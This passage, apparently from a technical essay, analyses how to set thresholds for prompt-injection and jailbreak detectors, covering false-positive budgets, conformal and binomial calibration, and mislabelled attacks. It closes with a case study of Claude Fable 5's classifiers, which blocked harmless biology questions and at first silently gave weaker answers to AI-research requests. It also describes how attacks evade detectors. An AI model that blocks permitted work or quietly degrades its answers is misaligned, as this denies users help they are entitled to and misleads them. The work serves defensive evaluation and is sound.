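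The detection rates may be too high, for two reasons. Jacob and colleagues left out attacks optimized by an algorithm because these take a lot of resources to produce, so the rates describe fairly simple injections. They also chose each threshold on the same test data they used to measure detection. They acknowledge this, note that a real operator might not have such data, and recommend that others use a validation set, a portion of data held back from training. Their own validation set had only about 1,000 examples. If half were benign, as in the training data, a 0.1% limit would have allowed only half of one benign input above the threshold. Following their advice at that limit would take thousands of benign examples.

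Results also depend heavily on the choice of benign test inputs. Akinrele and Gowda trained their detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on several unfamiliar collections, including one whose 339 benign prompts deliberately used the vocabulary of attacks. On that collection, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had a higher AUROC than a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, 0.92 against 0.88. But with at most 1% of benign prompts blocked, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the word-frequency classifier only 23%. The bell-curve detector, which has the same AUROC as the word-frequency classifier, would catch 37% at that limit.

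I would not put much weight on the reversal, because Akinrele and Gowda trained each detector on only three splits of the data, and DeBERTa's detection rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. The results for LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, are more striking. At a 5% budget, it caught 33% of attacks in a standard collection of injections but 0.3% in the collection with attack-like benign prompts. The attacks also differed between the two collections, so the benign prompts may not explain the whole drop. But benign inputs that resemble attacks force the threshold up, and every attack that scores below the new threshold passes.

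Akinrele and Gowda suspect that some detectors rank inputs well but fail under a tight limit on benign blocks because they are poorly calibrated, meaning their scores don't match true probabilities. They suggest testing whether it helps to use temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw output by a constant before turning it into a probability. This could make a threshold easier to interpret, but it can't improve a single detector's detection rate at a given limit, because it leaves the inputs in the same order. Fixing a detector that fails under a tight limit requires a better ranking of the highest-scoring inputs, which takes different training data or a different model.

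Their test on familiar data is also limited because it contained only 40 benign prompts. Blocking even one would give a benign block rate of 2.5%, so the detection rates reported there for a 1% budget are for a threshold that blocks no benign prompts.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a guardrail on AI agents, contains an extreme example. The guardrail uses a language model to judge whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, and flags them if the model's confidence that they don't is high enough. For example, it should flag an agent that tries to wire money to a stranger when the user asked about the weather in Tokyo. OpenAI tested six models on 1,000 synthetic records of agent activity, half of them containing misaligned actions. With at most 1% of benign records flagged, five of the models caught at least 98.6% of the misaligned ones. The sixth, gpt-4.1-nano,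 caught none, even though its AUROC was 0.943.

In the same results, that model's precision is 98.2% when it catches 80% of the misaligned records. At that precision, catching 400 of the 500 misaligned records means wrongly flagging seven or eight of the 500 benign ones, or about 1.5%. So the model seems to catch roughly 80% when the limit on benign blocks is 1.5% and nothing when it is 1%. Tied scores would explain this, because language models asked for a confidence often give round numbers. If eight benign records share the top value with hundreds of misaligned ones, no threshold can separate them.

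### Who chooses the budget

Neyman and Pearson wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two errors, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them. They compared this decision to Laplace's problem of how many judges should have to agree before a court convicts. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous the guilty would be if released.

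In practice, people often choose the limit by convention. Neyman and Pearson used 5% and 1% in their illustrations, and 5% is the default in Tong and colleagues' algorithm. Akinrele and Gowda report detection at limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, and OpenAI reports it at 1%. Jacob and colleagues instead consider deployment, and doubt that any provider would want a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use. Their argument rules out high limits without establishing which low limit to use.

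Setting the limit on benign blocks by convention can determine which detector an operator chooses. In the results above, InjecGuard beats PromptGuard at a 1% limit, loses to it at 0.1%, and beats it again at 0.05%. An operator comparing OpenAI's six models at 1% would reject gpt-4.1-nano as useless, but at 2% it would look respectable.

An operator can choose a better budget by starting from what its users would notice. If each message had an independent chance of being blocked, a harmless user who sent 20 messages would be blocked at least once 64% of the time with a 5% budget, 18% with a 1% budget and 2% with a 0.1% budget. The operator would need a budget of about 0.05% to interrupt no more than one such session in 100. In practice, blocks will cluster among people who work on sensitive subjects, so most users will see fewer and some will see many more.

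Starting from the harm of missed attacks can give a very different number. Suppose the operator of the bell-curve detector believed that a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a benign block. The best threshold would then be about 1.0, which blocks 16% of harmless inputs and still misses 16% of attacks. Hardly anyone would use such a product. This is the best argument for using a limit instead of a weighted sum, because the harm from benign blocks isn't a fixed amount per block. Past some rate of benign blocks, users leave or the company decides not to deploy the detector, and then it catches no attacks. The argument supports having a limit, but the limit should be based on evidence about what that rate is.

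The right budget also changes when the detector improves. Suppose the attack scores moved from N(2,1) to N(4,1). At a 1% budget, the miss rate would fall from 63% to 5%, but the last benign inputs blocked would now help catch very few additional attacks. An operator who still considered a miss 70 times as bad as a benign block should tighten the budget to about 0.4%. Compared with the 1% budget, this would miss about 44 more attacks a day and block about 6,100 fewer benign inputs, or about 140 fewer benign blocks for each additional miss.

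Letting the operator choose the limit also creates a conflict of interest. Benign blocks hurt the operator directly, through complaints and lost customers, while much of the harm from a missed attack falls on people who never used the product. A company therefore has a reason to set a lower limit than the public would want. Outsiders can't tell from the limit alone whether it has done so, because a limit of 0.1% may barely reduce detection with one detector and eliminate most of it with another. They would need the company to publish the miss rate at its chosen threshold, and preferably also at one that blocks slightly more benign inputs, so that they could see how many more attacks it lets through for each benign input it spares.

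## Guaranteeing the limit from a finite sample

If an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of its calibration set lies above it, the detector won't block exactly 1% of benign inputs in use. The calibration set is only a sample, and a different sample would have given a different threshold. An operator who has promised customers a limit may therefore want a threshold that is very likely to keep it. This stricter requirement is

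P(benign block rate > α) ≤ δ,

where the probability is over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, and δ is the chance it accepts of breaking the budget, often 5%.

### How often the plain rule breaks the budget

Suppose the operator has 1,000 distinct benign calibration scores and a 1% budget. The plain rule sets the threshold at the 11th highest score, leaving ten above it. The ideal threshold is the score that exactly 1% of all benign inputs exceed. If ten or fewer calibration scores exceed the ideal threshold, the 11th highest lies below it, and the operator blocks more than 1% of benign inputs. The number of calibration scores above the ideal threshold follows a binomial distribution with 1,000 trials and a 1% chance each, so it averages ten and is ten or fewer in 58% of samples. The plain rule therefore breaks the budget more often than not.

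The excess is usually modest. Across samples, the true benign block rate averages 1.1%, and about one sample in 20 gives a rate above 1.7%. At 1.7%, the service from the earlier sections would block about 7,000 more benign inputs a day than the operator planned. A larger calibration set makes the excess smaller but hardly less frequent. With 100,000 scores, the block rate under the plain rule still exceeds the limit about half the time, though by very little.

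Tong and colleagues showed this problem by simulating 1,000 datasets from the pair of bell curves used above, each with about 500 benign scores. They set a threshold on each dataset with a 5% limit on blocked benign inputs, and only about half of the thresholds kept the true block rate within 5%. They then tried cross-validation, which splits the benign data into five parts and averages the block rate over them, and again only about half met the limit. Cross-validation can't detect that a whole sample has unusually few high scores, because all five parts come from that sample.

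Tests of detectors often use the plain rule. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates prompt-injection detectors for AI agents, picks each 1% threshold on the same benign inputs it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. One of its test sets has 585 benign tool outputs, so a 1% limit allows five of them above the threshold. The true rate at such a threshold has about a 47% chance of exceeding 1%.

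### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues leave fewer calibration scores above the threshold, and use the binomial distribution to calculate how many fewer. They call this an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score.

The developer first splits the benign data in half at random and trains the detector on one half together with the attacks. An operator using a ready-made detector can skip this step and keep all its benign inputs for calibration. The detector then scores the n benign inputs held out from training, and the operator sorts the scores. Each score is a candidate threshold. If m scores lie above a candidate, the chance that it breaks the budget is

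v(m) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m,

which is the chance that m or fewer of the n scores lie above the ideal threshold. The operator picks the lowest candidate for which v(m) is at most δ. The table gives the results for n = 1,000 and a 1% budget.

| Calibration scores above the threshold | Chance of breaking the 1% budget | Average benign block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 1.10% |
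| 9 | 46% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 0.60% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.40% |
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.10% |

With δ = 5%, four scores may lie above the threshold. The formula holds for any score distribution, which is useful because detector scores rarely follow a standard one. If several inputs share a score, the chance of exceeding the limit can only be lower than the formula gives.

This confidence lowers the detection rate, because the operator now blocks 0.5% of benign inputs on average, half of what it was willing to block. For the bell-curve detector with attack scores averaging 2, detection falls from 37% at the ideal threshold to about 28%, so roughly 90 more of the 1,000 daily attacks get through. For about one sample in 20, the true benign block rate will be under 0.2%, and the detector will catch fewer than one attack in five.

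More benign data recovers most of the lost detection. With 10,000 scores, the operator can leave 83 above the threshold, which gives an average block rate of 0.84% and a detection rate of about 35%. With 100,000, the average block rate is about 0.95% and detection is within a percentage point of the ideal. A large service can therefore guarantee the 1% limit while losing almost no detection, provided it can establish that 100,000 inputs are benign. The loss mainly affects researchers with small test sets and operators who want a separate guarantee for each language or group of customers.

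### The smallest sample that can support a guarantee

The safest candidate is the highest benign score, with nothing above it. It breaks the budget only if all n calibration scores fall below the ideal threshold, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that is more than δ, no candidate will do. Solving (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ for n gives the minimum sample,

n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α).

With δ = 5%, the operator needs 299 benign inputs for a 1% budget, 2,995 for 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. The number needed is roughly three divided by the budget. Tong and colleagues give 59 for a 5% budget. They also list 45 for a 10% budget with δ = 5%, and 29 for a 5% budget with δ = 10%, but by their own formula these two numbers should be swapped.

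The minimum sample size is a poor target because an operator with 299 scores has to use the highest one as the threshold, which blocks only a third of a percent of benign inputs on average.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 1% and 5% limits using 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions. That is plenty to guarantee the 5% limit but too few to guarantee the 1% limit. Setting the threshold so that two of the 200 prompts fall above it would break the 1% limit 68% of the time, and setting it so that none do would still break the limit 13% of the time. Tehabsim and colleagues also measure the block rate on prompts they didn't use for calibration, which shows how far each threshold missed its target.

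An operator with too few benign inputs can assume a shape for the score distribution and extrapolate. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) does this by assuming that both classes follow bell curves with the same spread. The method was motivated by a lung cancer dataset with 31 patients in the class to be protected, about half the 59 that the umbrella algorithm needs. The assumption seems risky for safety detectors because, as PromptShield's results suggested, a few benign inputs can score far higher than bell curves would predict, and a small sample is likely to contain none of them.

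### Holding the budget on average

Split conformal calibration makes a weaker promise in return for a lower threshold. It ranks each new input among the calibration scores and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) ÷ (n + 1),

then flags the input if p ≤ α. If the new input is benign and comes from the same source as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance of flagging it is at most α. *ConformalGuard* (2026) proves this for language-model classifiers and uses it to decide which of their flags should trigger an action.

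With 1,000 scores and a 1% budget, p is at most 1% when nine or fewer calibration scores are as high as the new one. Conformal calibration therefore leaves nine scores above the threshold, one fewer than the plain rule. The benign block rate then averages just under 1% over all the samples the operator might have drawn, but 46% of those samples give a threshold that blocks more than 1% of benign inputs (second row of the table). An operator sets its threshold from one sample and may keep it for months, so the average over other samples matters little to its users. The average matters more to a researcher who repeats an experiment over many samples.

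*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compares both kinds of guarantee for monitors that score a model's output as it is generated. A monitor raises an alarm the first time its score crosses the threshold, and any alarm during a harmless conversation counts as one false alarm. The operator can therefore limit the share of harmless conversations interrupted by calibrating on the most suspicious score in each one, without assuming that messages are independent. The sample size is the number of conversations, so a 1% guarantee takes 299 harmless conversations, however many messages each contains.

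Their method for holding the limit on average is conformal risk control, which gives the same nine-in-1,000 rule for false alarms. To hold it with stated confidence, they calculate an upper bound on the true false-alarm rate at each threshold and choose the threshold that flags the most while keeping the bound within the limit. They use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which covers any loss between 0 and 1. Because a false alarm either happens or doesn't, the exact binomial calculation also applies, and it permits slightly more false alarms in the sample. With 1,000 scores, a 1% limit and δ = 5%, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows three scores above the threshold, while the umbrella algorithm allows four.

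Both methods kept false alarms within their targets in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments. In the mathematical reasoning tests, the average-based threshold caught more wrong answers than the stricter one, as expected. The share of harmful output caught depended mainly on the underlying detector. The monitors caught nearly all of it on a dataset for which the detector had been specially trained, but less than 80% when the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard scored conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. One experiment used targets from 5% to 50%, which are far looser than a production limit. The difference between the two guarantees matters most when only a few scores may lie above the threshold.

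### A bound that covers every threshold at once

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far the measured share of scores above a threshold can be from the true share, at every possible threshold simultaneously. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses it in a detector calibrated on several sources of prompts. With probability at least 1 − β, the error for every source is at most

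ε = √(log(2K ÷ β) ÷ 2n),

where K is the number of sources and n is the number of calibration scores from the source in question. With one source, 1,000 scores and β = 5%, ε is 4.3 percentage points. To guarantee a 1% budget, the operator would need a measured block rate of 1% minus 4.3 points, which is impossible. It would take over 18,000 benign scores just to bring ε down to one point, and even then none of them could lie above the threshold. A 0.1% budget would take over 1.8 million.

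The DKW bound is this loose because it allows for the same error at every threshold. With 1,000 scores, the measured share above a threshold has a standard deviation of 1.6 points when about half of the scores lie above it, but only 0.3 points when 1% do. Unlike DKW, the binomial calculation accounts for this difference. However, DKW lets an operator look at the whole curve before choosing a budget, while the umbrella algorithm's guarantee holds for a budget fixed in advance. That freedom could be worth having with a 20% budget and plenty of data, but it doesn't help an operator aiming for 1% with 1,000 inputs.

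### An audit of five detectors with paraphrases

The conformal method needs benign inputs comparable to the one being tested. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) gets them by paraphrasing. The idea is that a benign prompt and its paraphrases mean the same thing, so a detector's score for the original should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the scores for the paraphrases.

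Punjabi audited Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that look harmful. At their default thresholds, the detectors blocked between 5% and 92% of the benign paraphrases, so you can't infer a detector's block rate from the fact that it uses its default threshold. These rates would be much too high for ordinary traffic, because the test prompts were chosen to look harmful.

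The paper then proposes a separate threshold for each prompt, calibrated with paraphrases. This reduced the share of benign prompts blocked to between 11% and 23%, depending on the detector and the source of the prompts, but the detectors also caught far fewer harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a collection of such requests, the five detectors caught between 36% and 100% at their default thresholds. After calibration, Llama Guard 4 caught 42% and the other four caught between 10% and 14%. Those four flagged harmful requests about as rarely as harmless prompts, so their flags gave almost no information about whether a prompt was harmful.

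A benign block rate of 11% to 23% looks odd for a method meant to give exact control, and the number of paraphrases probably explains part of it. If a prompt has nine paraphrases, its rank among the ten texts can't give a p-value below 1/10, so the test can't flag anything at a limit under 10%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to memorized text, proves more generally that a test with too few comparison scores can never reject. Punjabi's abstract gives neither the nominal level nor the number of paraphrases, but it describes the four weak detection rates as near a "structural floor". A floor close to 10% would fit about nine paraphrases per prompt and a nominal level of about 10%. If that reading is right, the method wasn't set up for a 1% limit, which would require at least 99 paraphrases of every prompt.

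A 10% level still doesn't explain 23%. Even in a group of only 75 prompts, chance would rarely lift a true rate of 10% above about 17%. More likely, the originals and their paraphrases weren't interchangeable. People wrote many of these prompts to contain alarming words, and a paraphrase may replace "kill a process" with something milder, so the original tends to score highest. Punjabi's results support this explanation, since the ranks of the benign prompts were far from evenly spread for all five detectors. Ties can also make ranks uneven, but counting them conservatively lowers the block rate.

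Detection may also have dropped because a paraphrase of a harmful request is usually still harmful. If a detector correctly gives the request and its paraphrases equally high scores, a threshold based on those paraphrases will flag the original only as often as chance allows. The paper also describes a split conformal variant that uses one threshold for all prompts, which would avoid this problem and be easier to deploy.

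### What the guarantees assume

DKW and the umbrella algorithm require independent scores. The other methods don't, but they do require the calibration inputs and new benign inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Ordinary logs can easily fail both conditions. For example, a thousand prompts from 20 customers provide much less information about the next customer than a thousand prompts from a thousand customers, but the formulas use n = 1,000 in both cases. None of the guarantees hold for a benign population that the calibration set didn't represent.

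Processing calibration and test inputs differently can break exchangeability even when both come from the same population. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that paraphrasing only the test inputs breaks it, and that paraphrasing all the data restores it if paraphrasing a text twice has the same effect as paraphrasing it once. An operator that paraphrases incoming messages to disrupt attacks should therefore paraphrase its calibration set too.

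The detector's scores also have to be fixed before calibration. Training on the calibration inputs tends to lower their scores below those of fresh benign inputs, so the threshold comes out too low. This mistake is easy to make with a detector that learns only from safe data. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) build such a detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, which flags inputs unlike the safe examples it has seen. They treat setting the threshold from an independent safe sample as a separate procedure for deployment.

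Choosing between detectors on the calibration set has a similar effect. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector that reads a model's internal states, was selected from many configurations. For text, 53 configurations blocked at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs for both development models, and the final one had the lowest miss rate among them. Such a search favours configurations whose thresholds happen to be too low, because a low threshold misses fewer attacks. The paper reports error rates on separate test data that the search didn't use. An operator who also wants a guarantee can choose the configuration on one benign sample and set its threshold on another.

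Each recalibration brings a new chance of failure. With δ = 5% and a fresh sample every month, the chance that at least one of a year's 12 thresholds exceeds the budget could be as high as 46%.

### Attacks labelled as benign

Calibration also depends on correct labels. If some attacks in the calibration set are labeled benign, by accident or because somebody planted them, they count toward the number of benign inputs allowed above the threshold. The threshold rises, so the detector blocks fewer benign inputs than the limit allows and misses more attacks.

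Suppose 2% of a large calibration set consists of attacks mislabelled as benign, and the budget is 1%. For the bell-curve detector with attack scores averaging 2, the threshold rises from 2.33 to 2.60, the true benign block rate falls to about 0.5%, and the miss rate rises from 63% to 73%. The miss rate rises far more for a better detector. If attack scores average 4, it goes from 5% to 50%, because half of the mislabelled attacks are enough to fill the budget, which puts the threshold in the middle of the attack scores. The umbrella algorithm is especially sensitive to mislabelled attacks when the sample is small. If only four of 1,000 scores may lie above the threshold, five mislabelled attacks with the highest scores will determine it.

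Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, adapt the umbrella algorithm to this problem. Let m₀ be the share of truly benign inputs among those labelled benign, and m₁ the share of truly benign inputs among those labelled as attacks. At any threshold, the measured benign block rate exceeds the true one by

(1 − m₀) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) × (flag rate among labelled attacks − flag rate among labelled benign inputs).

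In the 2% example, with no benign inputs mislabelled as attacks, the detector at the ideal threshold flags 1.72% of the inputs labelled benign and 37.2% of those labelled as attacks. The formula gives an excess of 0.72 points, and subtracting it gives the correct block rate of 1%. The adapted algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on the measured block rate at each candidate threshold, subtracts the estimated excess, and picks the lowest candidate whose result is within the budget. It needs a further portion of the benign data to estimate the excess, as well as labelled attacks, so the operator can no longer set the threshold from benign inputs alone.

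Yao and colleagues tested the adapted algorithm on simulated data in which 5% of the labels in each class were wrong. They set the limit on blocked benign inputs at 10% and the allowed probability of exceeding it, δ, at 10%. With 2,000 examples per class, the original algorithm never exceeded the limit and missed 27% of attacks, while the adapted algorithm exceeded it in 9% of runs and missed 20%.

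The operator has to supply m₀ and m₁, and overestimating them is riskier for the budget than underestimating them. In tests by Yao and colleagues where 5% of labels were wrong, the algorithm exceeded the budget in 46% of runs with 2,000 examples per class when it was given a rate of 7%. When given 3%, it exceeded the budget in 0.5% of runs and missed 23% of attacks, which was still fewer than the original algorithm missed. Even unbiased estimates of the error rates failed to keep the budget with the required confidence, because such estimates are often too high. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend that someone who knows the data deliberately underestimate the rates.

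The correction also assumes that mislabelled attacks score like other attacks. Labellers are probably more likely to miss subtle attacks, and if the detector also scores those attacks lower, the formula subtracts too much and the threshold comes out too low.

Rereading the highest-scoring calibration inputs is a simpler remedy, because only the top few affect the threshold. With 1,000 inputs, checking the top 50 by hand would deal with most of the harm. But a reviewer who wrongly discards a harmless question about malware makes the opposite error, which lowers the threshold and blocks more benign inputs than the limit allows. *ConformalGuard* warns of a similar bias in inputs that count as legitimate because an automatic system or an analyst approved them. If the system approved only low-scoring inputs, the calibration set lacks the high-scoring legitimate inputs that should have set the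 threshold.

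## Limiting misses first and accepting more benign blocks

An operator who sets a limit on blocked benign inputs accepts whatever miss rate results, and at the strictest limit in its tests, even PromptShield missed half the injections. That miss rate may be tolerable for spam, but it is hard to defend for requests that could help somebody build a biological weapon, because one miss could do more harm than years of needless refusals. An operator screening for such requests can instead set the highest miss rate it will accept, then block as few benign inputs as that allows.

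The earlier argument for a budget was that nobody will keep using a detector that blocks too much. This assumes that the company would otherwise run the model without a detector. If it would instead withhold the model, users are better off with a detector that wrongly blocks half of all biology questions than with no model at all. The case for limiting misses first is strongest for a new model that can do dangerous things no other available model can. Once a rival offers the same capability with weaker safeguards, attackers can use the rival's model, and the extra blocks protect hardly anyone.

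### The same curve, read from the other axis

With the miss ceiling written as γ, the problem is to

minimize the benign block rate, subject to a miss rate of at most γ.

Lowering the threshold never lets more attacks through, so the best threshold is the highest one that keeps the miss rate within γ. The operator uses the same ROC curve as before, but now finds a detection rate of 1 − γ on the vertical axis and reads off the benign block rate, instead of the reverse. Wherever the curve is rising, each point on it solves both problems, with the limits set to that point's own benign block rate and miss rate. Neyman and Pearson's result also still applies, so the best rule blocks x when L(x) > c, with c now chosen to make the miss rate exactly γ.

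The table applies three ceilings to the service from the earlier sections, which gets 999,000 benign inputs a day. Benign scores follow N(0,1), and attack scores follow N(2,1) for the weaker detector and N(4,1) for the stronger one.

| Miss ceiling γ | Benign block rate, weaker detector | Benign blocks per day | Benign block rate, stronger detector | Benign blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 361,000 | 0.9% | 9,300 |
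| 1% | 63% | 627,000 | 4.7% | 47,000 |
| 0.1% | 86% | 861,000 | 18% | 181,000 |

The weaker detector misses 63% of attacks under a 1% budget and blocks 63% of benign inputs under a 1% miss ceiling. The numbers match because the two bell curves have the same width, which may not be true of real scores. By the formula given earlier, the 1% miss ceiling is right for somebody who considers a miss about 14,000 times as bad as a benign block, while the 1% budget is right for somebody who considers it about 70 times as bad. For a bioweapons request, even 14,000 may be too low.

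Suppose attackers learn to disguise their requests, so that the average attack score against the stronger detector falls from 4 to 3. If an operator limits benign blocks to 1%, its miss rate rises from 4.7% to 25%. If it instead limits misses to 1%, it has to lower its threshold, and its benign block rate rises from 4.7% to 25%. The choice of limit therefore determines whether potential victims or harmless users are worse off when attacks improve.

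### The evidence a miss ceiling needs

An operator has to test the detector on attacks to show that its miss rate is under the ceiling. The minimum sample is the same as for a benign-block budget. A detector with a 1% miss rate would catch all of 299 independent attacks only 4.95% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹), so catching all 299 supports a 1% ceiling at 95% confidence. The operator needs 473 attacks to support the same claim if the detector misses one, and 628 if it misses two.

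The guarantee is weaker than for benign inputs, however, because it only covers attacks drawn the same way as the test attacks. Reflex-Guard caught all 100 Base64 attacks, which would support an upper limit of about 3% on its miss rate for that kind of attack, but at the same threshold it missed every DrAttack prompt. If a detector always misses a method that makes up 5% of real attacks, its real miss rate is at least 5%, no matter how many attacks of other kinds the operator has tested.

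Benign traffic is much easier to sample than attacks. A large service can draw thousands of ordinary requests from yesterday's logs and do it again next month, and harmless users aren't looking for what the detector misses. The service can't draw a representative sample of attacks, because it mostly knows about the ones it caught, and future attackers will choose their methods after seeing what fails today.

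Independent test prompts are also harder to obtain. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an outside partner had tested the model with harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, both with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of the requests, according to Anthropic, which didn't say how many there were. For example, ten requests combined with 30 techniques would make 300 prompts, but if the detector recognized the ten topics, the other 290 prompts would add little evidence. The result also covers the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so it doesn't measure the detector's miss rate.

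Even a proven 1% ceiling on the miss rate wouldn't prevent a catastrophe by itself. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic therefore aims to make successful jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

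Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons. For Fable 5, it extended the block to most requests about biology and chemistry, and broadly to offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic said it expanded the biology block because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

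The stated trigger rate of under 5% of sessions was an average over all users, and the rate was far higher on the subjects the classifiers covered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back for about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. The article also reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The classifiers must therefore have fired on more than a third of these exam questions.

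Users soon found harmless questions that Fable 5 wouldn't answer. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026), a Polish report on tests by The Verge, lists questions about mitochondria, hay fever, asthma drugs and how mRNA vaccines work. Fable 5 did explain what TNT is and how armies have used chlorine as a weapon.

A low threshold alone doesn't easily explain one complaint. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who said that Fable 5 fell back at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!". A classifier that scored only that message would be very unlikely to flag it. The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including its memory of the user, so stored text about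 his work may have triggered them. The cause may also have been a bug.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

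Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30 when the controls ended, gives the fullest account of the company's reasoning. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin means a lower threshold τ, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

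Anthropic has published neither a miss ceiling nor a miss rate for these classifiers, so Fable 5 isn't an exact example of the reversed problem. But the priorities are the same, since Anthropic accepted more benign blocks to be more confident of catching harmful requests. A margin also gives some protection against attacks that nobody has tested. If the stronger detector in the table used the 0.1% miss ceiling, and attackers then lowered their average score from 4 to 3, the miss rate would rise only to about 1.8%. However, the detector would block 18% of benign inputs from the start.

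In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers should block the first two, which are prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, which both attackers and professional defenders do. The third category, low-risk dual use, includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find. Anthropic would allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction, mainly as a safety margin against missing high-risk ones. The fourth category is benign work such as debugging, and any blocks there are errors caused by this margin. Anthropic can adjust the size of the margin without changing what it considers harmful.

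Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique had only reached into the margin, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't establish an upper limit on misses in general. The episode shows how one reported bypass can raise the benign block rate for everybody when an operator prioritizes limiting misses.

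Complaints resumed when Fable 5 returned on July 1. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes posts from users whose questions had set off the safeguards. Some had asked about caterpillars and mitochondria, and a physician, Derya Unutmaz, had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research.

### Falling back instead of refusing

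Falling back to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to justify because a weaker answer is better for a harmless user than a refusal. Suppose an operator considers a miss 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, so the expected-cost rule sets the threshold at a 1% chance of attack. If a fallback answer is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. This assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker nothing dangerous, so the operator needs a second model that is useful but lacks the capability that made the first one risky.

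Anthropic chooses the fallback model by subject and changes the choice as models improve. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 now go to Opus 5, and flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that pose the greatest risk. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable and falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use biology.

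On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much a user loses when a task is diverted. A single false flag can also affect more than one answer, because the conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger the classifier again. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) includes user reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface get no fallback unless they set one up.

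Users see a notice when the model changes, which lets them rephrase the request or take it elsewhere but also tells an attacker that a prompt failed. Anthropic at first gave no such notice for requests about developing frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to these requests, and the resulting backlash led Anthropic to apologize and make the fallback visible within days. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and have very few false positives. If that is right, telling users about a block is one reason a detector needs a wider margin. Most users would still probably prefer more fallbacks to answers they can't trust.

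### What the August retuning changed

In early August 2026 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier and said that, in its own testing, the number of biology-related fallbacks across its products had fallen by about 85%. The figure doesn't give the share of biology requests that still fall back, and it doesn't cover cybersecurity fallbacks. If 95% of biology requests fell back at launch, an 85% reduction would leave about 14% falling back.

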